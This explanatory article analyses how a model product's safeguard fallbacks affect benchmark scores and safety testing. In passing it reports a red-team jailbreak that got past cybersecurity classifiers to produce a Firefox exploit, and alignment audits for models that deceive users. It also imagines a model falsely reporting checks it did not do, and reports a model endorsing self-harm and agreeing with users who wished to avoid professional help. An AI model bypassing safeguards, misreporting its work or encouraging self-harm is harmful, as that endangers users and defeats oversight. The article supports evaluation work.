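Fable was unavailable from June 12 to July 1 because of US export controls, and Anthropic has changed its safeguards several times since then.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Model that takes flagged requests |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with very broad safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
| June 11 | Anthropic announces a visible fallback for frontier model development | Opus 4.8 |
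| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Opus 4.8 |
| August 7 | Biology fallbacks fall by about 85% | Opus 5 for biology |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 has about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 replaces Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5, if the rule from June still applies |

The stricter classifier in July led many users to believe that Anthropic had made the model itself worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking company found the cause in a day. The product was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, and the model's weights had not changed.

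For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's list of permitted and restricted content to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says people should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. The new classifier is supposed to allow questions like the high-school biology ones that Fable 5 blocked in June's outside test.

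Fable 5 still passed on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic gave the example of live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

Anthropic described the 85% figure in two different ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks in its tests. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the same figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is accurate, a working biologist may have noticed much less improvement. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate.

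The 60% figure for cybersecurity is similarly ambiguous, because Anthropic described it once as a fall in false positives and once as a fall in all interventions per session in Claude Code. Fable 5.1 could now search source code for vulnerabilities, but it still did not handle requests for penetration testing (authorized attacks that check a system's defenses) or for writing exploits.

Anthropic also made distillation harder in September. New API accounts could no longer edit Claude's side of an earlier conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning, a trick that had let people extract that reasoning and train other models on it.

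### Which model takes the fallbacks now

The June system card said that flagged requests would fall back to the most recent Opus model, so the destination can change while the name "Fable" stays the same. A flagged biology question to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 in June and to Opus 5 in August. Under that rule, flagged biology questions to Fable 5.2 now likely go to Opus 5.5. This is less certain for cybersecurity, because in the tests that Anthropic published with Fable 5.1, cybersecurity tasks still went to Opus 4.8 after Opus 5 had come out.

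The newer Opus models also weaken the original argument for falling back. With safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 also scored slightly higher on a protein design test, 82.6% to 79.1%. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, so it can hardly regard Opus 5.5 as safe because it is weaker. Any protection now has to come largely from Opus's own guardrails. An honest user, though, loses much less from a fallback to Opus 5.5 than from a fallback to Opus 4.8 in June.

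### Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and verified access

Anthropic has kept this arrangement through two new versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the product for general use. The two products differ only in their safeguards, as Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than in June. A fast mode produces text up to two and a half times as quickly for twice the price.

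Access to Mythos has widened since June, when only Glasswing partners had it. By September Anthropic had two application routes, although Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organizations. In September the Cyber Verification Program, which is for defensive security work, offered only certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. It now also includes Mythos 5.2.

The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, does the same for biomedical research. Its members get safeguards designed for professional research in their field. The other safeguards stay in place, so a drug researcher using Mythos can still trigger a cybersecurity classifier.

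Some customers benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review, now runs on Mythos 5.2. A company can use that product to get the model's help with its own code, but Anthropic limits what else the company can ask the model to do.

Releasing the model this way also reduced customers' privacy. At launch, Anthropic required all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic from business customers, to be kept for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Some companies can't accept this rule because they have promised their clients that no outside supplier will keep the clients' data.

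In September Anthropic announced a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and runs the automated checks there. By default, the customer's staff do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, and members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had that arrangement can keep it for Mythos 5.2.

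## What does a benchmark score say about a product that switches models?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results, and its score normally describes one model at one setting. When Claude Fable 5 is tested, its guardrails may send some tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, in which case the score averages the work of two models. That score depends on how many tasks the guardrails send, which ones, and how the tester counts them.

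### The mixture formula

Suppose a product passes a share f of the tasks to a second model. Its score is then

product score = (1 − f) × A + f × B

where A is the first model's score on the tasks it keeps and B is the second model's score on the tasks it receives. Published tables usually give each model's score on the whole benchmark, and it is tempting to use those for A and B. But a guardrail doesn't pick tasks at random, so both A and B are scores on selected tasks and may differ a lot from the overall ones.

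A hypothetical benchmark has 80 ordinary programming tasks and 20 security tasks. The first model solves 90% of the ordinary tasks and 60% of the security tasks, or 84% overall. The second solves 80% and 40%, or 72% overall. If the guardrail sends all the security tasks and no others to the second model, the product scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%. Weighting the models' overall scores the same way would have predicted 0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 72 = 81.6%.

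A rearranged version of the formula shows where the difference comes from:

product score = first model's overall score − f × (first model's lead on the handed-over tasks)

The lead is the score the first model would have had on those tasks minus the second model's score. In the example, the lead is 20 points on security tasks but 12 on average, so the product loses 4 points rather than the 2.4 calculated from the average lead.

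### A worked example from Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 programming tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. According to the June system card, Anthropic gave each model five attempts at every task, 445 trials in all, at high reasoning effort. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, about 93 of them, a safeguard fired and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

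A weighted average of the two overall scores is 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or 86.9%. Fable scored 2.6 points lower. If the trials it kept scored 88%, the ones it handed over scored only about 70%, well below either model's average. That estimate rises to 78% if the kept trials scored 86%, and falls to 63% if they scored 90%.

The rearranged formula doesn't require a guess about the kept trials. Fable scored 3.7 points below Mythos, and dividing 3.7 by 0.209, the share of trials handed over, gives about 18. So, chance aside, Mythos would have scored about 18 points higher than the fallback on the handed-over trials, although its lead over Opus on the whole benchmark is only 5.3 points.

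One possible cause of the shortfall is that the safeguards fired on tasks where Mythos is unusually far ahead of Opus. Difficulty alone would not explain it. If both models scored ten points lower on the flagged tasks than on the whole benchmark, the tasks that Fable kept would be correspondingly easier, and the product would still score 86.9%. The gap between the models does widen on some security work. In Anthropic's test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. A few flagged tasks with a gap that large could account for the whole shortfall.

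The handover may also hurt performance, because Opus took over partway through, with files half edited, a plan it had not chosen and some of the time already used. On other tasks it may have benefited from a good start, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

Chance could also explain why Fable scored 2.6 points below the predicted 86.9%. If the attempts are independent, the difference has a standard error (the typical size of a chance variation) of up to about 2 points. GPT-5.5's score also differed by 2 points between two measurements that used the same test software and effort level. Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, measured 81%, and Anthropic measured 83%.

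Anthropic could separate these causes with data it has or could easily collect. Per-task results would show how Mythos and Opus did on the tasks that triggered the safeguards. Comparing Opus's results on the same tasks after a handover and from a fresh start would show how much the handover hurt its performance. The cleanest test would be to run Mythos with the classifier in the background, as in Anthropic's December 2025 trial, recording where it would have intervened but letting the model continue. More attempts per task would reduce the noise in these comparisons.

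### Why a small loss can hide many handovers

On SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, so frequent fallbacks to it should have lowered Fable's score noticeably. If the flagged tasks were typical, a fallback rate of about 3% would explain the 0.3-point difference, but chance could also explain it. For this kind of programming, Mythos's score is a good guide to the performance a Fable customer gets.

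A product can also keep its score when it hands many tasks to a second model, provided that model is good at them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives two scores from the testing company Vals AI for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted every flag as a failure.

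Those two scores are enough to estimate the fallback rate. The difference between them, 37.6 points, is the share of all questions that Opus answered correctly, so Opus must have received at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have received more than 44.4%, because Fable answered 55.6% correctly itself. Roughly two in five answers therefore came from the weaker model, yet the blended score of 93.18% was within a point of the 94.1% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5. Someone who saw only the blended score would have had no reason to suspect the fallback.

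### Fable's cybersecurity ability

Nearly every task in cybersecurity tests triggers Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic did not publish Fable's scores on these tests, but inferred that its performance was "nearly identical to Opus 4.8" because the classifiers had fired consistently across all of them.

The most detailed evidence comes from ExploitBench, which uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 turns to build an attack. It can reach up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 milestones in runs where the test software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early. Opus 4.8 reached 5.56.

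Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. The conclusion that Fable therefore performs like Opus assumes that the work done before the flag adds little, and that Opus does no better continuing that work than starting fresh. Twenty-seven turns is only 9% of the allowance, but a strong model could use them to study the patch, find the fault and cause a crash, all of which earn milestones. Some runs may also have been flagged much later than the average.

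The Firefox test offers some support for Anthropic's inference. In that test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely turned it into a working exploit, whereas Mythos usually did. If Mythos's advantage lies mostly in the final steps, a safeguard that fires early removes most of it. ExploitBench automatically records the milestones each run passes, so Anthropic could have checked this directly by counting how many each run had passed when the safeguard fired.

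The inference also applies only to people who make their requests openly. An attacker who gets past the classifier can use Mythos's abilities, so the fallback can't be used to judge how dangerous a successful jailbreak would be.

Anthropic treated ProgramBench similarly. In that test, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation, which is work that Fable's cybersecurity classifiers block. Mythos scored 84% to 93%, depending on the number of attempts, and Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%. Anthropic left out Fable's result. The omission is strange from a customer's point of view, because ProgramBench is a programming test, and a customer with an honest reason to rebuild an old program would have got a refusal or an answer from Opus.

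### Two products in one table

The system card's summary table has one column for Mythos 5 and another for Fable 5. Of its 26 rows, four have scores for both, 15 for Mythos only and seven for Fable only. Some of these rows are shown below, with scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (programming) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
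| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 59.0 | not given | 49.8 |
| BioMysteryBench, hard questions (biology) | 46.1 | not given | 40 |
| FrontierCode Diamond (programming) | not given | 29.3 | 13.4 |
| OfficeQA Pro (office documents) | not given | 57.9 | 48.1 |

According to the table's note, Fable's scores include its safeguards and fallback, and the card states which of the two products Anthropic tested in each case. Even so, a reader looking for the best Claude score in each row will mix scores from both products without noticing. This matters most in biology, where Fable handed off most requests at launch. A Fable customer working on problems like those in BioMysteryBench should have expected results closer to Opus's 40% than to 46.1%.

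Anthropic's launch post may have made the confusion worse. The software vendor Pickaxe reported that the post's table merged the pair into one column and showed the higher score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, that would have listed the public product at 88.0% when customers could expect 84.3%.

Comparisons with other companies have the same weakness. Anthropic took most of the figures for its rivals from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. It ran ExploitBench with all safeguards off, and warns that its results may not be comparable with entries from products tested as customers use them.

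Some differences in scores come from how the test was run rather than from the fallback. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, measured Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, with fallback on 9% of the tasks. That is six points below the 59.0% Anthropic reported for Mythos. If the flagged tasks were typical ones, fallback would have lowered the score by less than one point, and even if Opus had got them all wrong, the score would have fallen only to about 53.7%. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in how the two companies ran the test. Artificial Analysis also measured Opus 4.8 at least three points lower than Anthropic did.

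### How independent testers counted fallbacks

When Fable 5 came out, outside testers couldn't access Mythos 5, so they had to decide how to handle the flagged tasks. Most used the API, where they could turn on the fallback or accept refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes four different choices.

| Tester | What it did with flagged tasks | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus's answers | 64.9 on its index, in first place |
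| Vals AI | Published scores with fallback and with refusals as failures | 75.14% and 74.92% on its index |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks that Fable did alone | 22.8% alone, 17.6% with a fallback, 22.0% overall |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Did not run its verified tests | None |

The public had no verified score for Fable 5 on the ARC Prize Foundation's well-known reasoning test because the foundation didn't want its private test questions to fall under Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule. This reason had nothing to do with fallbacks.

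Each way of counting suits a different customer. The blended score is the relevant one for someone using the Claude app. For a developer who hasn't turned on the API fallback, refusals should count as failures. The score on the tasks Fable did alone suits people whose work never triggers the safeguards, but comparing it with another model's score is fair only if both scores cover the same tasks. Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks with checkable results, reports such a comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 15.8% on the tasks Fable did alone.

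Vals AI's method is the most useful because readers can choose between the two scores and use them to estimate the fallback rate. The scores differed by only 0.22 points on its overall index, but on GPQA Diamond, using the lower score moved Fable down 92 places.

The mixture formula can also reveal inconsistent figures. "Agents' Last Exam" reports that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. It also reports scores of 22.8% on one group of tasks, 17.6% on the other and 22.0% overall, which together imply that only about 15% of the tasks were in the lower-scoring group. The paper must have counted refusals on a different basis from the scores.

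The fallback rate depends heavily on the tasks in a benchmark. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks across its whole index, mostly on scientific questions, but on just 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, which imitates professional work such as preparing documents. A law firm's rate would be closer to the 2%, and a university chemistry department's might well have been closer to the two in five on GPQA Diamond.

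*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That was true for outside testers in June, but Anthropic measured the model with the safeguards off, and nobody outside the company could check its figures. The article's other criticism has held up better. Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time, so a score measured with them on may not apply to later versions of the product.

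### When the safeguards change after the test

Anthropic's launch page for Fable 5.1 in September 2026 is an example. As paddo reported, it gave scores for both products on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, Fable 5.1 55.8% and Opus 5 52.3%.

Anthropic attributed the 5.1-point gap between the two products to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" had intervened. The blogger concluded that customers were losing about 8% of the score because protections against cyberattacks interfered with unrelated tasks. That is probably right for the version Anthropic tested. But the wording implies that Fable 5.1 went on sale with newer, more precise safeguards, so the product people could buy might score higher than 55.8%. Each score also had a standard error of about two points,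 so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger than 5.1.

In the same release, a harsher rule applied to OSWorld and AutomationBench. Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened, which sets B to zero in the formula. Its scores on these benchmarks are therefore closer to what a developer without the API fallback would see than to what people got in the Claude app.

Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, scored Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in June but listed it at 55.5% in September. Revised safeguards, a different fallback model or a change in the test could each explain the rise, and readers can't tell which from the product's name.

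### Effort settings, test software and the app

Reasoning effort can affect a benchmark score more than the fallback does. In September, Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 at all five of its effort settings. The model's index score rose from 58 at the lowest setting to 66 at the highest, while its text output rose elevenfold. Opus 5 scored 63 at its highest setting. Which model scores higher therefore depends on the settings, and a customer who runs Fable 5.1 at low effort to save money may get weaker performance than Opus 5 offers at its highest setting.

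Developers usually report scores from their best settings. Most Mythos 5 scores in the system card were measured at maximum effort, though Terminal-Bench 2.1 used high effort and FrontierCode used the level between the two. These settings are defensible for testing what a model can do, but the scores are a poor guide to a chat app that uses a lower default to reduce waiting.

The software that connects a model to a test can also change the result. Before testing Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced the program it had used for Terminal-Bench because, at one effort level, the old program timed out 2.7 times as often as the new one. Time limits affect a model more when it thinks for longer, so the old program could have made higher effort look less useful than it was.

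Most published scores come from the API, where Wang and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy on standard questions than in the app. With Fable, the fallback could make a much larger difference, in the app's favor. A tester who left the API at its default in June would have recorded about 56% on GPQA Diamond, while app users were getting about 93%.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

The best-known case of a company testing one configuration and releasing another is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, though it didn't involve a router or a guardrail. Meta released the model for anyone to download in April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick in second place.

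The model on LMArena was an "experimental chat version", which Meta had mentioned in its announcement but did not release. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji, and voters seemed to like them. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to human preferences. It published more than 2,000 of the votes so that people could see the answers, and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it placed around 32nd.

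Nobody outside Meta could use the model that earned second place. The Fable scores have a better basis, since vetted partners can use Mythos and the public can use the blended product. In both cases, though, a customer could read one configuration's score and receive a different configuration under nearly the same name.

LMArena promised to update its policies to prevent further confusion. Other testers now include more of the configuration in an entry's name. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, for example, includes "Max Effort" and "Default Fallback" in its label for Fable 5.1. A label like that would have exposed the Maverick problem immediately, but it doesn't show how often the fallback happened. Artificial Analysis reported that separately, as about 4% of the text produced across its index. That figure can't be compared with June's 8% of tasks, because Opus may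 write only part of the answer to a task.

### Fable 5.2 in the rankings

*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index in November with a score of 65. Tasks took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 on average, and the first word took more than four minutes to appear. O'Shei reasonably concludes that this configuration suits overnight work better than conversation. Few people chatting with Claude would wait that long, so the score reflects a use of Fable 5.2 that is rare in the chat app.

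His post doesn't give a fallback rate. If Artificial Analysis kept its practice from the two earlier versions, the 65 is a blended score that includes some answers from Opus. It also can't be compared with the 66 that Fable 5.1 got in September, because the index has evidently changed since then. The later comparison page lists Fable 5.1 at 53 and Opus 5 at 51, compared with 66 and 63 in September.

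The research group Epoch AI also puts Fable 5.2 at the top of its Capabilities Index, together with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The index merges results from many benchmarks into one number, which makes fallbacks harder to trace. Readers can't tell from the ranking how often fallbacks occurred on each benchmark, and the rate can differ twentyfold between two benchmarks, as it did for Fable 5 in June. They also can't tell how testers counted flagged tasks, which may vary.

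Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks taken from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of an employee. A buyer can run a similar test with a few dozen of their own tasks, using the app or API and the effort level they plan to pay for, and count how many tasks fall back to another model.

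## Should safety be tested on the bare model or on the whole product?

A safety result, like a benchmark score, applies only to the configuration tested. Testers can switch the safeguards off to learn what a model is able and inclined to do, or leave them on to learn what customers will get. A product can do well with safeguards on even if its model does badly without them. Which test an evaluator should rely on depends mostly on the kind of harm they are worried about.

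### The case for testing the product

The best-known argument against concentrating on the model is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that people in AI take it for granted that safety belongs to the model, and rarely say so. In their view, this assumption leads companies to invest heavily in red teaming, which means attacking a model before release to find its faults. It also leads policymakers to look for an amount of training computation above which a model is risky enough to regulate. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

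They argue that whether a model's output is harmful depends on context. Suppose someone asks for a friendly email telling a colleague to open the attached invoice. An accountant or a fraudster could use the same text, and the model can't see the attachment to tell which it is. A mail provider can scan the attachment, so its filter is a better place to stop the fraud. Counting how often a model agrees to write such emails would reveal very little about how much fraud the model causes.

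Harm can also come from how a product's parts interact. In the workplace chatbot that Neumann and Singh imagined, the answering model followed the instructions it received, and the trouble began with a database and a classifier.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. He considered it unhelpful to rule out either approach entirely. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how to choose between them. One reasonable way is to consider where the information needed to recognize the harm is available. A working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever asks for it, so a model can learn to withhold it. In the invoice email example, the facts that determine whether the request is harmful are outside the conversation.

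### The case for testing the bare model

Guardrails can be bypassed or lifted. Trajectory Labs, one of the companies that tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards for Anthropic, got past a nearly identical set on Opus 4.8 and had the model exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. Adapting the jailbreak to the final safeguards took five days. Anthropic and OpenAI also lift some safeguards for customers they have verified.

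Providers also change safeguards after a test. Anthropic describes its safety scores for Fable 5 as a snapshot from early June 2026, because it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models. By early September it had revised its biology and cybersecurity classifiers. Results for the bare model remain valid after such changes as long as the weights stay the same.

Someone who stole the weights would get the model without the guardrails. Anthropic (2026) thinks a highly sophisticated, well-funded state attacker who made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. It doesn't believe such attackers are currently prioritizing this.

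A simple formula shows when these possibilities matter:

expected harm = (1 − p) × harm with safeguards + p × harm without safeguards

Suppose the safeguards fail or are missing in 1% of cases, and bad tax advice does 1 unit of harm with working safeguards and 3 units without. The expected harm is 1.02 units, and 97% of it occurs with the safeguards working. Now suppose requests for help with a weapon lead to 1 unit of harm with working safeguards and 10,000 without. The expected harm is about 101 units, and less than 1% of it occurs with the safeguards working. A test of the whole product with its safeguards working would therefore cover nearly all the risk from the tax advice but almost none of the risk from the weapon.

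Anthropic follows similar reasoning in biology. It treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Because of that judgment about the bare model, it uses real-time classifiers, controls who can be exempt from them, pays for reports of jailbreaks and protects the weights against theft. A test of Fable 5 alone might have shown only that the product hands off most biology questions, which would have given Anthropic little reason to guard the weights.

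### One model, several safety scores

In Anthropic's June tests, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of harmful requests through the API and 98.51% with the app's system prompt added. The prompt also raised its over-refusal rate from 0.01% to 0.49%. Mythos 5, with no safeguards beyond its training, responded harmlessly to 97.09% of the harmful requests. The difference from Fable 5's API result is within the margin of error, so Fable 5's classifiers and fallback had no measurable effect on this test. That isn't surprising, because the test covers 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy and the classifiers look for only a few subjects.

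The prompt prevented about 157 harmful responses per 10,000 harmful requests and added about 48 refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. If fewer than about 23% of requests on these sensitive subjects are harmful, the refusals the prompt adds outnumber the harmful responses it prevents. Anthropic could still be right to use it, because a harmful response can do much more damage than a refusal.

Differences between configurations are larger in long conversations. To test such conversations, Anthropic's experts describe a fictional user's personality, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user. Anthropic then calculates the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The table gives the results for two subjects, with margins of error in percentage points.

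| Model | Self-harm, API without system prompt | Self-harm, Claude app | Child safety, API without system prompt | Child safety, Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) | 88% (±5) | 96% (±3) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) | 89% (±3) | 96% (±2) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) | 92% (±3) | 85% (±4) |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | not offered | 89% (±5) | not offered |

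On self-harm, the three public models rank in opposite orders in the API and the app, so a buyer would pick Sonnet 4.6 from the API scores alone but Fable 5 from the app scores alone. The margins of error are wide enough that the exact order is uncertain, and Anthropic always tested Fable with extended reasoning but averaged the Opus and Sonnet scores over runs with and without it. Still, chance can't plausibly explain Fable's 38-point rise from the API to the app.

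Sonnet 4.6 did worse on child safety with the app's system prompt than without it. A system prompt can therefore lower a model's safety score as well as raise it, so a provider has to test the model and prompt together.

Single-message tests would have missed most of this. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 99.34% of the time through the API and 99.95% in the app.

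### The self-harm regressions

On the long self-harm conversations through the API, the earlier model, Mythos Preview, scored 70% and Mythos 5 scored 54%. With margins of error of 13 and 14 points, the drop could be due to chance. But Anthropic's experts read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall, which makes a real decline more likely.

The most noticeable problem was that Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker. Clinicians disagree about this advice, and nobody has shown that it reduces the urge to self-harm. Mythos 5 was also more likely to introduce a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned, for instance by describing distress as depression. Like Mythos Preview, it sometimes endorsed self-harm as an effective way of coping or agreed with a user's wish to avoid professional help.

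Anthropic rewrote the app's system prompt before the release to address all of these faults. The new prompt made the substitutes and diagnoses less frequent and partly reduced the agreement about avoiding help. It had less effect on the endorsement of self-harm as a way of coping, one of the more serious faults, which was in the model's weights and largely remained. Anthropic may try to fix that fault through training. A good part of the app's safety on this subject therefore came from the system prompt.

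### What this means for developers

A developer who builds a support service on the API without a system prompt gets the model that scored 58%, although it has the same name as the product in the app. Anthropic encourages developers whose users may be in distress to add safeguards comparable to its own. Developers can start from the app prompts that Anthropic publishes, but they will usually add a persona and instructions of their own, and neither the 58% nor the 96% was measured on that new configuration.

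The app and the bare model can differ in details as specific as which helpline they recommend. The app's prompt tells Claude to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline. If a developer leaves that instruction out, the model may still suggest the National Eating Disorders Association's line, which no longer operates. On single messages about disordered eating, Fable 5 scored 97.88% through the API and 99.67% in the app, but a developer couldn't tell from either score that the model might recommend a defunct helpline.

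Summaries of the model's reasoning are another risk. In a few cases, including some on child safety, they contained sensitive material that the final answer had correctly left out. Testers who grade only final answers would call such a response safe. Anthropic advises developers to limit who can see these summaries if users may include children or people with bad intentions.

Neighboring results in the same document can come from different configurations. Anthropic measured political even-handedness with the public system prompt, but ran a standard test of social bias only with no system prompt. A developer whose service has its own prompt can't assume either result applies to that service.

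### Why Anthropic tested alignment without the safeguards

An alignment assessment examines what a model tends to do without being told to, such as deceiving its user or taking reckless steps to finish a task. Anthropic ran its main assessment on Mythos 5, the bare model. Fable's guardrails would have interfered with the test, because they replace the model under study with Opus 4.8 whenever a scenario touches on hacking or biology. They also screen mainly for dangerous subjects, so they offer little protection against a model that lies about its work on a spreadsheet.

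Anthropic also ran a smaller audit of Fable 5 with the safeguards on, with about 440 investigations per model. More than half of the Fable transcripts involved a fallback, so Anthropic describes Fable's tendencies as a mixture of two models' behavior.

Most customers get a very different mixture. At launch, fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions had a fallback. Suppose that Mythos 5 misleads its user in 4% of conversations and Opus 4.8 in 1%, whatever the subject, and that a fallback hands over the whole conversation. If 55% of the conversations in an audit with safeguards on fall back, the audit finds a rate of 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 1, or 2.35%. If only 5% of customers' conversations fall back, customers are misled in 3.85% of all their conversations. In this example, testing the bare model gives 4%, which is much closer to the customers' rate than the audit's 2.35%.

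The size of the audit also limits what it can detect. If a behavior never appears in 440 independent conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. Fewer than 220 of the Fable transcripts came from Fable's own model throughout, so the upper limit for that model is at least 1.4%. An audit of this size could easily miss behavior that occurs once in a thousand conversations, and that behavior could still affect many people every day.

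The product is still worth auditing as a whole, because a handover may create faults that neither model has alone and that testing each model separately would miss. For example, Opus 4.8 might continue a harmful plan that it would never have started, or falsely report that it had checked work done before it took over.

Anthropic's conclusions about the bare model also depend partly on the product. Because it was releasing the weights to the public as Fable 5, it also had to consider whether a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Neither risk had applied to Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use.

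### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

Arguments about configuration are hard to settle after a test, as a dispute in autumn 2026 shows. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to study how AI products answer questions about the US midterms. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them, in the same words, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search.

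*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were inaccurate or out of date. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

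Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web.

The objection was plausible, since a model used through the API without web search will often give last year's deadline. But the whole study collected 1,571,181 citations in 151,872 answers, about ten per answer, so most of the products must have been searching most of the time. Because that average covers seven products, it can't show whether Claude was searching in the part of the test that used the API.

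The nonprofit's answer is good if its web test was large enough. A tester needs roughly 180 answers from each interface to reliably detect a fall in the error rate from one in three to one in five. Anthropic could have compared the interfaces itself by sending the October questions through both and publishing the answers.

Companies made a similar objection in 2024, and it was partly right. Proof News then put six questions to each of four consumer chatbots. Meta AI and Gemini gave stock replies that were safe but not very informative, whereas their API versions had given wrong answers. Claude and ChatGPT did better on some questions than they had through the API. For example, both now correctly explained that Texas restricts campaign clothing at polling places. But they still didn't refer voters to the information sites their makers had promised to use, and Claude linked to a Nevada website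 that doesn't exist.

### The UK test of July 2026

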